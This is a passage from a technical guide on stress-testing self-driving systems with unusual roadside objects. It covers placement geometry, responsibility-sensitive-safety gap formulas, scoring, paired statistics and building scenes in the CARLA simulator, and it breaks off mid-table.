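A train cannot swerve, and it stops slowly. Braking at 1 m/s² from 50 km/h, it travels nearly 100 metres before stopping, while a car braking at 8 m/s² from that speed needs about 12 metres. A planner that is designed to assume other road users will help avoid a collision will therefore greatly overestimate a train's ability to do so.

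On 7 January 2026, a Waymo car drove onto the light-rail tracks in Phoenix, Arizona, and stopped as a train approached. Its passenger got out, and the car continued along the tracks near another train, according to the AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Entered Phoenix Light-Rail Tracks, Prompting Passenger to Exit*. IBTimes UK's *Local Films Daring Escape as Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Train Tracks* (2026) reported that video showed the car reversing and that trains were approaching from both directions. Nobody was hurt.

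The car's first mistake was driving onto the tracks, and it may have done so without misreading a train. A test with a train on a parallel track should therefore check both whether the car reacts properly to the train and whether it stays off the track once the train has gone.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires human supervision, has had trouble at level crossings. Six Tesla drivers described such problems to NBC News, according to Newser's *Drivers Say Self-Driving Teslas Struggle at Railroad Crossings* (2025). When NBC joined one of them for a follow-up test, the software again failed to detect an oncoming train. By August 2026, NBC had documented more than 40 accounts of Teslas failing at crossings, Electrek (2026) reported.

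These accounts show that the failures happen, but not how often, and they mix several possible causes. In March 2026, a Model 3 on Full Self-Driving drove through crossing barriers near Los Angeles at 23 mph (37 km/h), according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ drives through railroad crossing barriers in viral video* (2026). Barriers are standard traffic equipment, so this was not a failure to recognise a strange object. To test how a system responds to the train itself, a tester needs some scenes without barriers or flashing lights.

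Senator Markey's office (2025) published a letter urging NHTSA to act on Tesla's problems because an error at a rail crossing can kill many people at once. That risk is a good reason to include a train, even though trains are familiar.

### Measuring the position across the road

After choosing the object, the tester has to specify its position precisely enough for someone else to repeat the test. "In the adjacent lane" is too vague, because objects in the same spot can block very different amounts of road.

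Lateral offset is the distance between the centre of the object and the centre of the ego lane, measured across the road. The gap between the object and the ego lane is more informative. It can be worked out as follows:

$$c = d - \frac{w}{2} - \frac{L}{2}$$

Here $d$ is the lateral offset, $w$ is the object's full width across the road and $L$ is the width of the ego lane. The gap between the object and the lane line is $c$. If the object reaches over the line, $c$ is negative and its magnitude is the distance over the line.

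Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide. An object in the middle of the adjacent lane then has a lateral offset of 3.5 metres. If it is an elephant 1.5 metres wide, standing parallel to the road, the gap is:

$$c = 3.5 - 0.75 - 1.75 = 1.0 \text{ m}$$

Now replace the elephant with a Cessna Skyhawk, a common light airplane, pointing along the road. Textron Aviation's *Skyhawk* (2024), the manufacturer's data sheet, gives a wingspan of 11.00 metres. The gap becomes:

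$$c = 3.5 - 5.5 - 1.75 = -3.75 \text{ m}$$

The wing reaches 3.75 metres past the lane line, which is 2 metres past the centre of the ego lane and 25 centimetres past its far edge. The airplane therefore blocks the whole ego lane at wing height, although all its wheels are in the adjacent lane.

The airplane from the Las Vegas crash, a DA20-C1, is almost as wide. EASA (2022), the European aviation regulator, lists its wingspan as 10.87 metres, so the wing would reach just over 1.9 metres past the centre of the ego lane.

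The two types have wings at different heights. The DA20-C1 has low wings, and a collision with one shattered an SUV's windshield. The Skyhawk's wings are above its cabin, and the airplane is 2.72 metres tall. A low car might fit under the wing, but a van or a car with sensors on its roof would not. The clearance under the wing isn't in the data sheet, so the tester has to measure it on the 3D model before deciding whether the lane is blocked.

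Height can also affect detection. Driving software has to ignore bridges and overhead signs, or the car would stop for every one. If it does this by discarding everything above a certain height, it may also discard an airplane's high wing.

### Making the airplane harmless

An intact Skyhawk cannot stand in one 3.5-metre lane without reaching into another, whichever way it is turned. It is 8.28 metres long, so its fuselage spans more than two lanes if it stands across the road. At an angle it takes up less room, but simple geometry shows that it is never narrower than about 6.6 metres.

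One solution is to move the airplane farther away. With its wings level across the road, its centre has to be at least 7.25 metres from the centre of the ego lane to keep the wingtip behind the line. That puts the airplane's centre slightly past the middle of the lane beyond the adjacent one. The other solution is to remove the wings, as workers did after the Las Vegas crash so that they could take the airplane away on a flatbed truck.

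Between "harmless" and "blocked" there is a range of positions that the tester should not skip. Suppose the ego vehicle is 2 metres wide and drives in the middle of its lane, with 75 centimetres free on each side:

| Airplane's lateral offset | Position of the wingtip |
|---|---|
| 7.25 m | At the lane line |
| 7.0 m | 25 cm inside the ego lane, 50 cm from the car's side |
| 6.5 m | In line with the car's side |
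| 3.5 m | Beyond the far edge of the ego lane |

At an offset of 7 metres, the car would miss the wingtip by half a metre, and the tester has to decide in advance what the car should do. Testing in 25-centimetre steps around these offsets would show where a system changes its behaviour, and whether it responds to the wing or only once the fuselage is close.

### The other placement variables

The tester should set the object's distance according to the car's speed. At 40 km/h, a car braking gently, at 3 m/s², needs about 21 metres to stop, or about 26 metres if the system takes half a second to respond. An object that enters the lane 30 metres ahead therefore leaves room for an ordinary stop, while one that enters 15 metres ahead requires hard braking. At 80 km/h, the same gentle stop takes more than 90 metres, including the response time, so a 30-metre test that is easy at 40 km/h becomes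 nearly impossible.

**Heading** is the angle between the object and the road. A boat 6 metres long and 2.4 metres wide, lying lengthwise in the middle of the adjacent lane, leaves a gap of 55 centimetres to the lane line. If the boat is turned across the road, it extends 1.25 metres into the ego lane. Heading also changes what the sensors record, since a boat looks different from behind than from the side. An elephant's heading may help predict where it will walk next.

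Airplanes have caused crashes both while stopped and while moving. In August 2024, a car hit a small airplane that had already stopped on Interstate 840 in North Carolina, according to ABC News' *Small plane makes emergency landing on highway, then is hit*. In February 2026, a Beechcraft Bonanza struck three cars while landing on a busy road in Georgia, according to PBS News' *Small plane strikes 3 vehicles in Georgia after making emergency landing* (2026).

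A moving object needs a speed, a direction and a starting moment. The gap to the lane line also affects how soon it enters the lane. An elephant walking sideways at 1.5 metres a second takes 0.7 seconds to cross a gap of 1 metre, but less than 0.2 seconds to cross one of 25 centimetres. It is usually better to start the movement when the ego vehicle reaches a set distance from the object than at a set time. With a set time, a car that has slowed down early will be farther away when the elephant moves and will face an easier test.

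**Visibility.** Another vehicle can hide part of the object, and the part still visible may be the one that matters. If a parked van hides an airplane's fuselage, the sensors may record only a thin wing over the ego lane. Delivery robots are low enough to disappear behind a car. The tester should keep the van or car in both scenes of a counterfactual pair, because it may affect the driving even without the object.

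A boat, elephant or airplane on a trailer moves with the towing vehicle, so the system can predict its path from that vehicle. Without the trailer, the system loses this cue, and different movements become realistic. For example, an elephant could step into the next lane, which it couldn't do from inside a closed trailer.

Even a modest plan produces many scenes. Three gaps, three distances, four headings and two settings for each of the other three variables give 288 combinations per object, without varying speed or weather. Some combinations make no sense, such as a train on a boat trailer, but hundreds remain across the five objects.

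Testers can start with fewer scenes by fixing one basic scene and changing one variable at a time, which takes only 11 scenes per object. This makes failures easier to explain, but it misses those that occur only when variables are combined. For example, a system might handle a moving elephant and a half-hidden one, but fail when the elephant is both moving and half hidden. Testers can look for such failures by running a random sample of the remaining combinations. They can also vary the object itself. Waymo's engineers changed the height of simulated pedestrians and the angle at which they ran into traffic.

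### Why each object needs two versions

The tester needs one version of the scenario in which the elephant steps into the ego lane and another in which it stays out. Otherwise, a car could pass by braking for everything unusual or by ignoring everything unusual.

The two versions should also look alike until the correct response changes. If the dangerous elephants always appear 15 metres ahead and the harmless ones 30 metres ahead, a system can pass by reacting to distance alone. A more reliable test uses the same elephant at the same distances and turns it towards the ego lane in only some runs.

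A stationary airplane can be dangerous, so its two versions differ in lateral offset or in whether its wings are attached. For a train, the tester can run the same train past the car on two roads that look the same at first, one where the track stays parallel to the ego lane and one where it curves across it. The system then has to use the rails and any signals to predict where the train will go.

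## Defining and scoring the correct response

Before running either version of a scene, the tester writes down what the car must do to pass. This depends mainly on whether the object can enter the ego vehicle's path, and how soon. The criteria below are for an ego vehicle driving at 40 km/h in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane:

| Scene | Correct response | The car fails if it |
|---|---|---|
| Boat on a parked trailer, 55 cm outside the ego lane | Continue | Stops, leaves its lane or brakes harder than 2 m/s² |
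| Elephant standing 1 m outside the ego lane | Continue, or slow and widen the gap | Stops, leaves its lane or brakes harder than 3 m/s² |
| Airplane wingtip 25 cm inside the ego lane | Slow and widen the gap, change lane, or stop | Passes within 75 cm of the wing or enters an occupied lane |
| Elephant walking into the ego lane 30 m ahead | Stop, or change lane if another is free | Touches the elephant or enters an occupied lane |
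| Train on a track that crosses the ego lane | Stop before the track | Drives onto the track |

The limits in the last column are examples, and another tester might choose different ones. They should be numbers, because every car's speed varies a little and testers could disagree about what "continue normally" means. Gerstenecker and colleagues expect a car passing a harmless object, such as a construction site in the adjacent lane, to drive on without unnecessary slowing, lane changes or hesitation, but someone still has to decide how much slowing is unnecessary.

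### Where good drivers would disagree

One careful driver might pass the standing elephant at 40 km/h, while another might slow to 25 km/h and move half a metre away from it. Slowing down is reasonable because it cuts the stopping distance from about 13 metres to 6.5, assuming a response time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s². Drivers would disagree even more about the airplane. Some would edge past the wingtip, and others would stop because they could not judge the gap.

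A tester who compares the car with one reference path will fail some acceptable responses. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in a benchmark that adds hazards to real camera recordings. It defines 21 tasks, each with a region the car must stay out of, a set of safety constraints and several acceptable responses, such as stopping, yielding or going around. The recorded driver's path could not be used as the right answer because it might run straight through the added hazard.

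They also rejected scenes in which the hazard would create an ambiguous conflict. That makes scoring easier, but doing the same here would remove the wingtip scenes, which are among the most informative. It is better to keep them and accept a range of responses. One way to set the range is to have a dozen experienced drivers drive the scene in a simulator and accept any response between the most and least cautious of theirs, provided nobody crashed.

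### A formula for the gap

How much space the car should leave beside an object is partly a matter of taste, but Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules, includes a widely used formula for the minimum. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposes these rules and proves that there will be no collisions if all road users follow them.

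Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS is more about breaking safety down into checkable conditions than about how to drive. This makes it useful for scoring. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) uses it to monitor an ego car during tests, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) uses it to classify scenarios as safe or dangerous.

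The formula covers a bad but limited case. For a short response time, the car and the object both accelerate sideways towards each other. Then both brake sideways until neither is moving sideways, and some space must be left between them. The minimum safe gap is the sum of the distances that the two cover towards each other, plus that space:

$$d_{\min} = \mu + \left[s_{\text{car}} + s_{\text{object}}\right]_+$$

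Each distance $s$ can be worked out as follows:

$$s = u\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(u + a\rho)^2}{2b}$$

Here $u$ is the initial sideways speed of the car or the object, positive if it is moving towards the other, and $\rho$ is the response time. The sideways acceleration is $a$ and the sideways braking is $b$. The first two terms give the distance covered during the response time, and the last gives the distance covered while braking. The fixed margin $\mu$ is the space left at the end, and the plus sign means that a negative result in the brackets counts as zero.

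This calculation assumes a response time of 0.5 seconds, sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of 0.8 m/s². In the formula, the car and a parked boat both start with no sideways speed and reach 0.1 m/s. Each moves 2.5 cm during the response time and 0.6 cm while braking, so the gap must be about 6 cm plus the margin. The parked boat won't move sideways, but allowing for its movement adds only 3 cm.

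An elephant stepping towards the car at 1.5 m/s needs far more space:

- During the response time, it speeds up to 1.6 m/s and covers 0.78 metres.
- While slowing to a stop at 0.8 m/s², it covers another 1.6 metres.
- The car's own share is 0.03 metres, as before.

The required gap is about 2.4 metres plus the margin. If the car is 2 metres wide and the elephant starts 1 metre outside the lane, the gap is 1.75 metres. Even if the car moves half a metre away within its lane, the gap is still too small, so it has to brake or change lane. The boat in the first row of the table is 1.3 metres from the car's side, which is plenty unless the tester chooses a very large margin.

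### How much depends on the assumptions

The elephant's result depends heavily on how quickly it can stop. Sideways braking of 0.8 m/s² might suit a car drifting out of its lane, but an elephant can probably stop within a step or two. If it brakes at 3 m/s², the required gap falls from 2.4 metres to about 1.2 metres plus the margin. With a margin of 50 cm, the actual gap of 1.75 metres is then enough.

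The constants have no official values. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of an open-source RSS library, describes them as undefined and open for discussion or regulation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set them. Until they do, the tester should publish the values used along with the results and check whether reasonable alternatives would turn passes into failures.

The choice of margin alone can determine whether a response counts as safe. For vehicles of unusual shape, such as a car with an open door, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the rules to the worst-placed point, which on an airplane may be the wingtip. When the wingtip is 25 cm inside the ego lane, it is 50 cm from the side of a centred car, and the formula requires 6 cm plus the margin. Driving on in the middle of the lane is therefore safe by this rule with a margin of 40 cm and unsafe with one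 of 50 cm. The 75 cm limit in the opening table is stricter than either.

### Does a rule for vehicles fit an animal?

The formula requires the same gap for a standing elephant and a parked boat, because neither is moving sideways. When the elephant takes its first step, the required gap jumps from 6 cm to 2.4 m. A human driver would already have been wary, so the tester should not use the formula to count slowing for a standing elephant as a mistake.

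RSS also assigns duties to both parties, and an elephant will not fulfil its duties. Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization* notes that every traffic participant has a response time and must respect certain acceleration limits. The proof that no collisions will occur depends on this behaviour.

The problem arises when the elephant steps out close to the car. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only if the sideways gap and the distance along the road are both too short. Whichever became too short last determines who has to do what. If the car is travelling at 40 km/h, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during its half-second response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², its minimum safe distance along the road to a stationary object is about 24 metres.

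If the elephant steps out 30 metres ahead, the sideways gap becomes too short first. The distance along the road becomes too short when the car is 24 metres away, and the car then has to brake, which is a sensible result.

If the elephant steps out 15 metres ahead, the distance along the road is already too short when the sideways gap becomes too short. The basic rule then restricts only sideways movement, so the elephant has to stop walking, but a car driving straight ahead doesn't have to do anything more.

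Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also require the car to avoid a collision when the other party breaks the rules, if it can do so without causing another. But the elephant breaks the rules only if it keeps walking after its own half-second response time. If the car waits for this and then takes another half second to react, it has less than 4 metres left and would need to brake at nearly 16 m/s², far beyond its ability. If it reacts to the elephant's first step, it has 9.4 metres left and needs about 6.5 m/s², which is hard but possible on a dry road.

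Intel's library is even less suited to this scene because, according to *ad rss lib*, it leaves out evasive manoeuvres and hidden objects. A tester who relied on the library alone and entered the elephant as a vehicle could pass a car that drove straight into the elephant.

Treating the elephant as a pedestrian works better. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the same ideas to pedestrians and other road users, with different parameters and possible routes. On a residential street, they assume that a standing pedestrian could set off in any direction. A pedestrian who accelerates at 2 m/s² during a half-second delay, then brakes at the same rate, covers 50 cm, so the car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius.

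The tester still has to decide who has priority. In the RSS paper, pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street, while drivers on some roads with sidewalks may assume that nobody will suddenly run out. No such convention exists for elephants, and the tester can't simply assume the worst, because a car that expected every standing animal to charge could never drive past one.

RSS therefore works well for measuring the gap to an elephant, but it is a poor way to assign blame for hitting one. To assign blame, the tester should ask whether the car could have stopped if it had reacted to the elephant's first visible step.

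### Braking for an object that enters the lane

Whether the car could have stopped is a matter of simple physics. If an object blocks the lane at a distance $d$ and the car is to stop 1 metre short of it, the constant braking required from speed $v$ is:

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(d - 1)}$$

It is convenient to express the distance as warning time, meaning how long the car would take to reach the object at its current speed. At 40 km/h, the results are as follows:

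| Warning time | Distance | Braking needed if the car reacts at once | Braking needed if it reacts after 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 22.2 m | 2.9 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 16.7 m | 3.9 m/s² | 6.1 m/s² |
| 1 s | 11.1 m | 6.1 m/s² | 13.6 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 5.6 m | 13.6 m/s² | Impossible |

A passenger car can brake at about 8 m/s² on a dry road. With half a second of warning, no car can pass this test by braking, however good its software is. With a full second, a car passes only if it reacts quickly. A car that reacts instantly needs about 0.8 seconds of warning to stop 1 metre short, and one that takes half a second to respond needs about 1.3 seconds. A wet road would raise both figures.

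Theodoridis and colleagues counted how often this problem occurred in their scenes, where cars travelled at 5 to 40 km/h. Collisions that braking could not prevent occurred only in scenes with half a second of warning, where they made up 22% of one dataset and 28% of the other. The calculation ignores steering, which might prevent some of these collisions if there is free space beside the car.

Impossible scenes can still be useful, but they need a different pass criterion. The tester can require the car to brake as hard as possible and then compare the speeds at impact. In the half-second scene, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² from the start hits the object at about 21 km/h instead of 40.

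For an elephant in the adjacent lane, the tester should count the warning time from the elephant's first step. A system that reacts only when the elephant crosses the lane line loses the 0.7 seconds the elephant takes to reach it, which is nearly as long as the shortest warning that allows a stop.

### Scores for whole drives

In closed-loop tests, the tester can score the whole drive. Gerstenecker and colleagues use two measures from Bench2Drive, an earlier benchmark in the CARLA simulator. The first, the driving score, is the percentage of the route the car completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every collision or traffic offence. In CARLA's usual scheme, the factor for hitting another vehicle is 0.6, so a car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle scores 60.

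The second measure is the success rate, the percentage of routes the car finishes in time without any such offence. It is stricter because one collision makes the whole route a failure.

Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the driving score (DS) and success rate (SR) in a harmonic mean:

$$HM = \frac{2 \times DS \times SR}{DS + SR}$$

A system with a driving score of 80 and a success rate of 40% has a harmonic mean of 53, while the ordinary average would be 60. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower value, so a system cannot make up for many failed routes with a high driving score. Results on familiar and unfamiliar routes are then compared as a percentage change. A fall from 80 to 60, for example, is a drop of 25%.

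These scores are of limited use for an object that stays in the adjacent lane. A car that brakes sharply beside a harmless elephant, waits two seconds and then drives on may get full marks on both measures, because it finishes the route and hits nothing. In Fail2Drive, two models slowed by about 10% on average in scenes with harmless distractions, although their overall scores stayed high.

### Scores for single plans

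Open-loop tests need other measures because the car never carries out its plan. Theodoridis and colleagues call their main one the edit effect. They give the model the original recording and the edited one that contains the object, then score both plans in the edited scene:

$$\Delta M = M(\text{plan with the object visible}) - M(\text{plan with the object unseen})$$

$M$ can be any score, such as the percentage of plans that avoid a collision. Scoring the second plan against an object the model never saw shows what would have happened if the model had ignored the object. Suppose 30% of the plans avoid the elephant when the model can see it. If 10% would have avoided it anyway, perhaps because the car was about to turn, the edit effect is 20 percentage points.

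The model must generate both plans with the same random seed, a number that fixes its random choices. Otherwise it might produce two different plans for the same image, and the tester would mistake the difference for a reaction to the object.

**Contact speed** is the ego vehicle's speed when it hits something. Theodoridis and colleagues average it over the scenes in which both plans end in a collision that is the car's fault. The average shows when a model brakes too weakly to avoid the collision but enough to make it less severe. It leaves out the object's own speed, which matters far more for a train than for an elephant.

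The tester also has to define fault. In the rules that Theodoridis and colleagues use, a stopped car is never at fault, and a moving car is at fault if it hits something with its front. If the contact is with the side of the moving car, the car is at fault when the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist. When the other party is a moving vehicle, the car is at fault only if it is across two lanes or off the road. An elephant that walks into the side of a passing car could fall under either rule, so the tester should choose one beforehand. The pedestrian rule is safer because it favors systems that keep their distance.

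**The share of unchanged plans** measures how often a model ignores the object completely. Theodoridis and colleagues average the distance between matching points on the two plans over four seconds, and count the plan as unchanged if the average is below a threshold. They use four thresholds, from 5 cm to 50 cm. Even 50 cm is strict, since steady braking at only about 0.2 m/s² would move the plan by that much on average.

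A high share of unchanged plans is bad if the elephant blocks the lane, but good if the animal stands harmlessly beside the lane. A changed plan is also not necessarily safe. Luo and colleagues found that after a hazard appeared, the Impromptu VLA model moved its plans by 2.2 metres on average and the ST-P3 model by 1.6 metres, yet they entered the hazard region in 79% and 78% of scenes.

Luo and colleagues also score how much space the plan leaves. A plan gets no credit if it enters the hazard region, partial credit if it passes too close, and full credit if it keeps the required distance. A second score is highest when the plan keeps exactly the required distance and falls as the plan moves closer or farther away. If the required distance is 1 metre, passing at 3 metres scores one third. A low second score can mean either a needlessly wide detour or a pass that was too close, so it has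 to be read together with the first score.

### Measuring false reactions

None of these measures directly counts false reactions, so the tester also needs a false reaction rate. A simple version is the percentage of harmless runs in which the car does something that the criterion forbids and that it does not do in the comparison run. Suppose a car stops in 12 of 100 runs past a standing elephant, and for two of those 12 it also stops at the same place in the matching run without the elephant. The traffic or the road probably caused those two stops, so the rate is 10%.

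Testers should count hard braking, stopping and leaving the lane separately, because a swerve into oncoming traffic is much worse than a brief stop on an empty street. It also helps to record how much speed or time the car loses compared with the matching run, because a car that slows by 9 km/h beside every boat could stay within all the limits and still be a nuisance.

The comparison run should suit the purpose of the test. A developer who wants to know whether the car will annoy other drivers should compare the elephant with an empty lane, while one who wants to find a fault in the training data should compare it with a parked truck.

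### Why the harmless scenes have to stay in

It may be tempting to test only the scenes in which the elephant enters the lane, since those can kill people. Suppose three systems each drive through 100 dangerous scenes, all of which braking can solve, and 100 harmless ones:

| System | Dangerous scenes passed | Harmless scenes passed | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops for every unusual object | 100% | 0% | 0 |
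| Ignores every unusual object | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Judges each object, with some mistakes | 85% | 90% | 87 |

If the test includes only dangerous scenes, the first system scores highest, even though it would be unusable in traffic. Adding a few harmless scenes and reporting one overall percentage does not help much. If 90% of the scenes are dangerous, the first system still scores 90%, compared with 85.5% for the third. Testers should therefore report the pass rates for dangerous and harmless scenes side by side, or combine them in a harmonic mean, which is zero if either rate is zero.

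The same weakness affects benchmarks that contain only hazards. In ExceptionDrive, a plan to stand still would keep out of nearly every hazard region and score almost perfectly on the two main safety measures. The problem would show only in the score for excessive distance. A good result on such a benchmark would therefore prove little without a test of harmless scenes. This does not invalidate the poor results that Luo and colleagues found, because a planner that drives into a hazard has still failed.

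### Why paired runs need fewer trials

Suppose a tester runs 100 pairs of scenes, one with an elephant and one with a parked truck in the same place. The car passes 85 of the truck scenes and 75 of the elephant scenes. The gap might be due to the elephant or to chance, and the pairs help to decide which:

| | Passes with elephant | Fails with elephant |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes with truck** | 73 | 12 |
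| **Fails with truck** | 2 | 13 |

In 86 of the pairs, the result is the same with both objects. Thirteen of these are double failures, which may come from a sharp bend or heavy traffic and are not evidence about the elephant's effect. Only the 14 pairs with different results can be used to judge that effect. If the elephant made no difference, they should split about evenly, but they split 12 to 2.

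McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, measures how surprising such a split is:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(12 - 2)^2}{14} \approx 7.1$$

Here $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of each kind of pair with different results. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than about 5% of the time. With so few differing pairs, calculating the coin-toss probability directly is more accurate. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, has a probability of 1.3%.

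If the tester had used 100 truck scenes and 100 unrelated elephant scenes, the same pass rates would have been much weaker evidence. A standard test for two separate groups gives a probability of about 8%, which most researchers would not accept as a clear difference. To reach the same value of 7.1, the tester would need about 230 scenes of each kind, or about 460 runs instead of 200.

Pairing helps only because a scene that is difficult with one object tends to be difficult with the other. Even with pairing, a test can be too small. If only five pairs differ, the result is not significant at the 5% level even when all five differ in the same direction, so at least six are needed.

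Theodoridis and colleagues use a paired bootstrap for measures that are not pass or fail, such as contact speed. They repeatedly draw a random sample of scenes, keeping both results from each scene together, and recalculate the average difference. The range containing the middle 95% of these averages shows how uncertain the result is. If it includes zero, the object may have had no effect.

Both methods assume that the pairs are independent. Closed-loop simulations can vary from run to run, so it is sensible to repeat each scene, as Gerstenecker and colleagues did with three random seeds. But counting repeated runs as separate scenes will overstate the evidence. Testers should combine the repeats into one result per scene before comparing the pairs.

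## Staging the test in a game-engine simulator

After writing the scenes and pass criteria, the tester can start building the scenes in a simulator. Closed-loop research usually uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on Unreal Engine, a game engine. The engine keeps a 3D model of a town, moves traffic through it and draws the images that the ego vehicle's cameras would record.

Fail2Drive can save testers some work. It comes with a modified build of CARLA 0.9.15 that includes 17 animated animals, and Gerstenecker and colleagues run a hub where testers can share scenarios. Testers who want an airplane or a boat will probably still have to import one.

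### Importing the object

The tester starts with a 3D model of the object and should check its scale first. Unreal Engine measures in centimetres, while many modelling programs use metres. If the tester forgets to convert, a 3-metre elephant will be 3 centimetres tall and seem to be missing from the scene.

Smaller errors are harder to spot, so reading the object's dimensions back from the simulator is worthwhile. CARLA reports half of each dimension, measured from the centre of the object. A tester who mistakes the reported 75 cm for the full width of a 1.5-metre-wide elephant will calculate a gap of 1.4 metres to the ego lane when the real gap is 1 metre.

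The object's 3D model also needs a collision shape. The camera image comes from the object's visible surface, but physical contact and lidar depend on separate collision settings, which often use a much simpler shape. Without a collision shape, an elephant appears in the camera image but not in the lidar data, and the car drives through it. A driving model that uses both sensors might then fail because their data conflict, and the tester would wrongly attribute the failure to the elephant being unusual.

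Unreal can generate a collision shape automatically, which works well for a vending machine but badly for an airplane. A single box around a Skyhawk fills the space under its wings. The lidar then records a solid block 11 metres wide, and a low car that should fit under the wing hits the box instead. The tester can avoid this by building the shape from separate pieces for the fuselage, wings and tail.

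The object next needs a semantic label, the class that CARLA assigns to it in its own record of the scene. CARLA has no label for elephants, so the closest is "dynamic", which covers movable things. If the label is missing or wrong, the ordinary camera image still looks fine, but a script that counts the elephant's visible pixels may find none. The label does not affect a model that receives only sensor data.

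The tester must also decide whether CARLA treats the object as a pedestrian, a vehicle or a prop, and this choice can change the score. Under CARLA's usual penalties, a car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, while one that hits a prop instead scores 65. An elephant could reasonably be classed as either, so two testers could score the same crash differently.

### Checking that both sensors register it

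Before any test runs, the tester should park the ego vehicle 30 metres behind the object and record one frame from each sensor. CARLA has a special lidar that reports which object each point landed on, so counting the elephant's points is easy. The tester can then drive the car slowly into the object. Most faults show up as a mismatch between these checks:

| Camera image | Lidar points | Car drives into it | Likely cause |
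|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | None | Passes through | No collision shape |
| Elephant | None | Hits it | Collision shape set to ignore lidar rays |
| Elephant | A solid block | Hits empty air | Collision shape too simple |
| Nothing | Elephant | Hits something invisible | Visible surface hidden or missing |
| Elephant | Elephant, shifted sideways | Hits it too early or too late | Collision shape and visible surface not aligned |

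Even a correct setup makes some objects too easy to detect. In CARLA's standard lidar, the strength of a return depends on distance and not on the surface, so polished metal and elephant skin give equally strong returns at the same distance. Detecting a simulated airplane is therefore weak evidence that the lidar would detect a real one.

### Position and movement

CARLA's map gives the centre and width of every lane, so the tester can work out the object's position from its lateral offset. CARLA's sideways axis points right, while many robotics programs use one that points left. Testers often confuse the two, which puts the object on the wrong side of the car, perhaps on the sidewalk.

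Objects may also move as soon as the simulation starts. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) built on Fail2Drive and considered 23 roadside objects for one of their tests. Two failed the checks before the simulation started. Seven more passed those checks but tipped over, rolled, sank or fell through the road once it was running. The researchers found these seven by letting each object settle and rejecting any that moved more than 10 millimetres.

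The tester should check an object's placement at every position, not just one. A vending machine that stood upright in most of the scenes fell over in one as soon as the software placed it, before any car arrived.

A moving object needs a trigger. Suppose an elephant stands 1 metre outside the ego lane and walks sideways at 1.5 metres a second, and the tester wants it to reach the lane line when the car is 30 metres away. The elephant takes 0.7 seconds to get there, and the car covers about 7 metres in that time, so the trigger distance should be 37 metres. If the tester enters 30 instead, the elephant reaches the line when the car is only 23 metres away, which makes the test harder than planned.

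A car that stops 40 metres away never triggers the elephant to move, so the run times out and the tester may mistake a false reaction for a correct stop. Recording when the elephant starts to move prevents this. The scene also needs a way to end. In Fail2Drive's scenes with a completely blocked road, the software removes the obstacle after 60 seconds so that a car that has waited correctly can finish the route.

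### Traffic, weather and timing

Both runs in a counterfactual pair need the same traffic and weather. The tester can fix the traffic by giving CARLA the same random seed for both runs, but should still watch the recordings. In one scene that Bulat and colleagues built, oncoming cars entered the road 0.45 seconds apart and crashed into each other before the ego vehicle arrived.

Rain in CARLA changes the camera images, but it does not make the road slippery or weaken the lidar signal. Adding rain therefore does not test whether the car can stop on a wet road, because its stopping distance stays the same.

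The tester also has to choose how the simulator handles time. If the simulator runs continuously, a slow computer makes the car react late, and the same model gets different results on different machines. Most testers therefore make the simulator wait for the driving model before each step.

But because the simulator waits for the model, the test leaves out the model's delay. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured about 1.4 seconds per decision for SimLingo. In that time, a car at 40 km/h covers more than 15 metres and an elephant walks 2 metres. Neither moves while the simulator waits, so a pass does not show that the model could drive a real car at that speed.

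Runs can differ even when the seed is fixed. When Bulat and colleagues ran one scene five times with the same seed, they got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, when the physics engine produced different results. The repeated runs also take time. Testing seven driving agents on their seven sets of scenes took about 220 hours on one graphics processor.

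### Running the pair

The tester now runs the scene with and without the object. The tester can easily remove too much, for example by deleting a scenario file that also controlled the traffic. A difference between the two runs before the object comes into view is a sign of this mistake, because the car should be driving at nearly the same speed in both until then.

To check that the scene can be driven safely, testers can run Fail2Drive's rule-based expert, PDMLite-F2D, and see whether it finishes the route without an offence.

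A scene may still be possible when the expert fails, so measuring the free space is a more reliable check than running the expert. Bulat and colleagues placed a vending machine partly in the lane, leaving at least 2.32 metres for a car 1.84 metres wide. The expert supplied with Fail2Drive hit the machine in all 36 runs. Another model, HiP-AD, passed it cleanly in 20 of 36 runs, so a tester who relied on the expert alone would have rejected a workable scene.

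The expert also avoids only obstacles that the software has registered for it. If the tester adds a boat but forgets to register it, the expert may drive into it.

### How Fail2Drive applies the method

Fail2Drive consists of 200 short routes in 100 pairs, all in a large CARLA map with residential, industrial and rural areas. The routes average 219 metres, or about 20 seconds at 40 km/h, and each contains at most one planned situation, which makes failures easier to explain. Each pair has one ordinary route and one that contains something unfamiliar from one of 17 scenario classes.

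The comparison scene depends on the class. It replaces an animal crossing the road with a pedestrian, and an unfamiliar obstacle in the lane with a parked car or a standard construction site. If the unfamiliar object is harmless, the comparison scene usually leaves it out.

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models with three seeds each, which comes to 600 runs per model. Their success rates were as follows:

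| Model | Input | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes | Relative drop |
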